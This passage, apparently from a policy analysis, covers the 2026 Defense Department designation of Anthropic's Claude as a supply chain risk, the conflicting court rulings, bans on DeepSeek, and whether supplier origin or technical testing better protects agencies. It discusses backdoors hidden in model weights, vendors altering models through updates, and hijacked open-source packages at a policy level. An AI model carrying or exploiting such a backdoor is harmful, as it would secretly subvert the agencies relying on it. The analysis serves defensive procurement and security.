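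In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic. The dispute began over contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

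Two federal courts, applying different laws, have disagreed about the department's actions. In August a judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

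The majority's concern applies to any closed model, since the company that sells it controls its updates. That control alone doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The department could answer that Anthropic had openly objected to some uses and so had a motive to interfere with them. Critics of the department could reply that a supplier that states its limits in a contract is less of a hidden threat than one that says nothing. The quoted passage describes what Anthropic might do, not a version of Claude that it had secretly altered.

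Congress has also excluded AI by country of origin. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that section 1532 of the 2026 defence act prohibits Chinese and Russian AI systems and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. The law firm Freshfields compares such bans with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which targeted Chinese telecommunications equipment. Australia's February 2025 order went further in one respect, requiring government bodies in general, not only the defence department, to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

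### Origin or technical evidence

The best argument for judging components by origin is that testing can't prove a large model has no backdoor, and a clean result today wouldn't cover next month's update. A company's good intentions also offer little protection where a government can compel it to cooperate in secret. And a small agency can look up a supplier's country much more easily than it can examine billions of weights.

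Country of origin is a poor guide to the documented attacks, however. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Mastra and mistralai all came through the projects' genuine channels, and no country ban would have covered those projects. North Korea's hackers could hijack a Mastra maintainer's account, so they didn't need an agency to buy North Korean software. An agency that relied on country bans, without pinning versions, delaying updates and testing them, would have been exposed to all three attacks.

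A ban on a company can also cover uses that carry different risks. Staff who use DeepSeek's hosted service send documents to a company that Chinese authorities may be able to compel and that can change the model at any time. If the agency instead runs downloaded DeepSeek weights on a server without an internet connection, the company receives nothing and can't change the file. The weights could still contain a backdoor from training, but the agency could examine them and limit what the model can do.

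Origin is therefore most useful as a test for hosted services and for systems where one hidden failure could be disastrous. For a model that sorts pages on an isolated server, evidence about the file and tight limits on what the model can access should matter more than origin. Governments can use different tests for different systems, though a law that names a company leaves agencies less room to do this.

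An origin rule for models also depends on good inventories. A contractor could fine-tune a banned company's open weights, rename the result and deliver it under its own name. The agency would then have to rely on the base-model field, which the contractor fills in.
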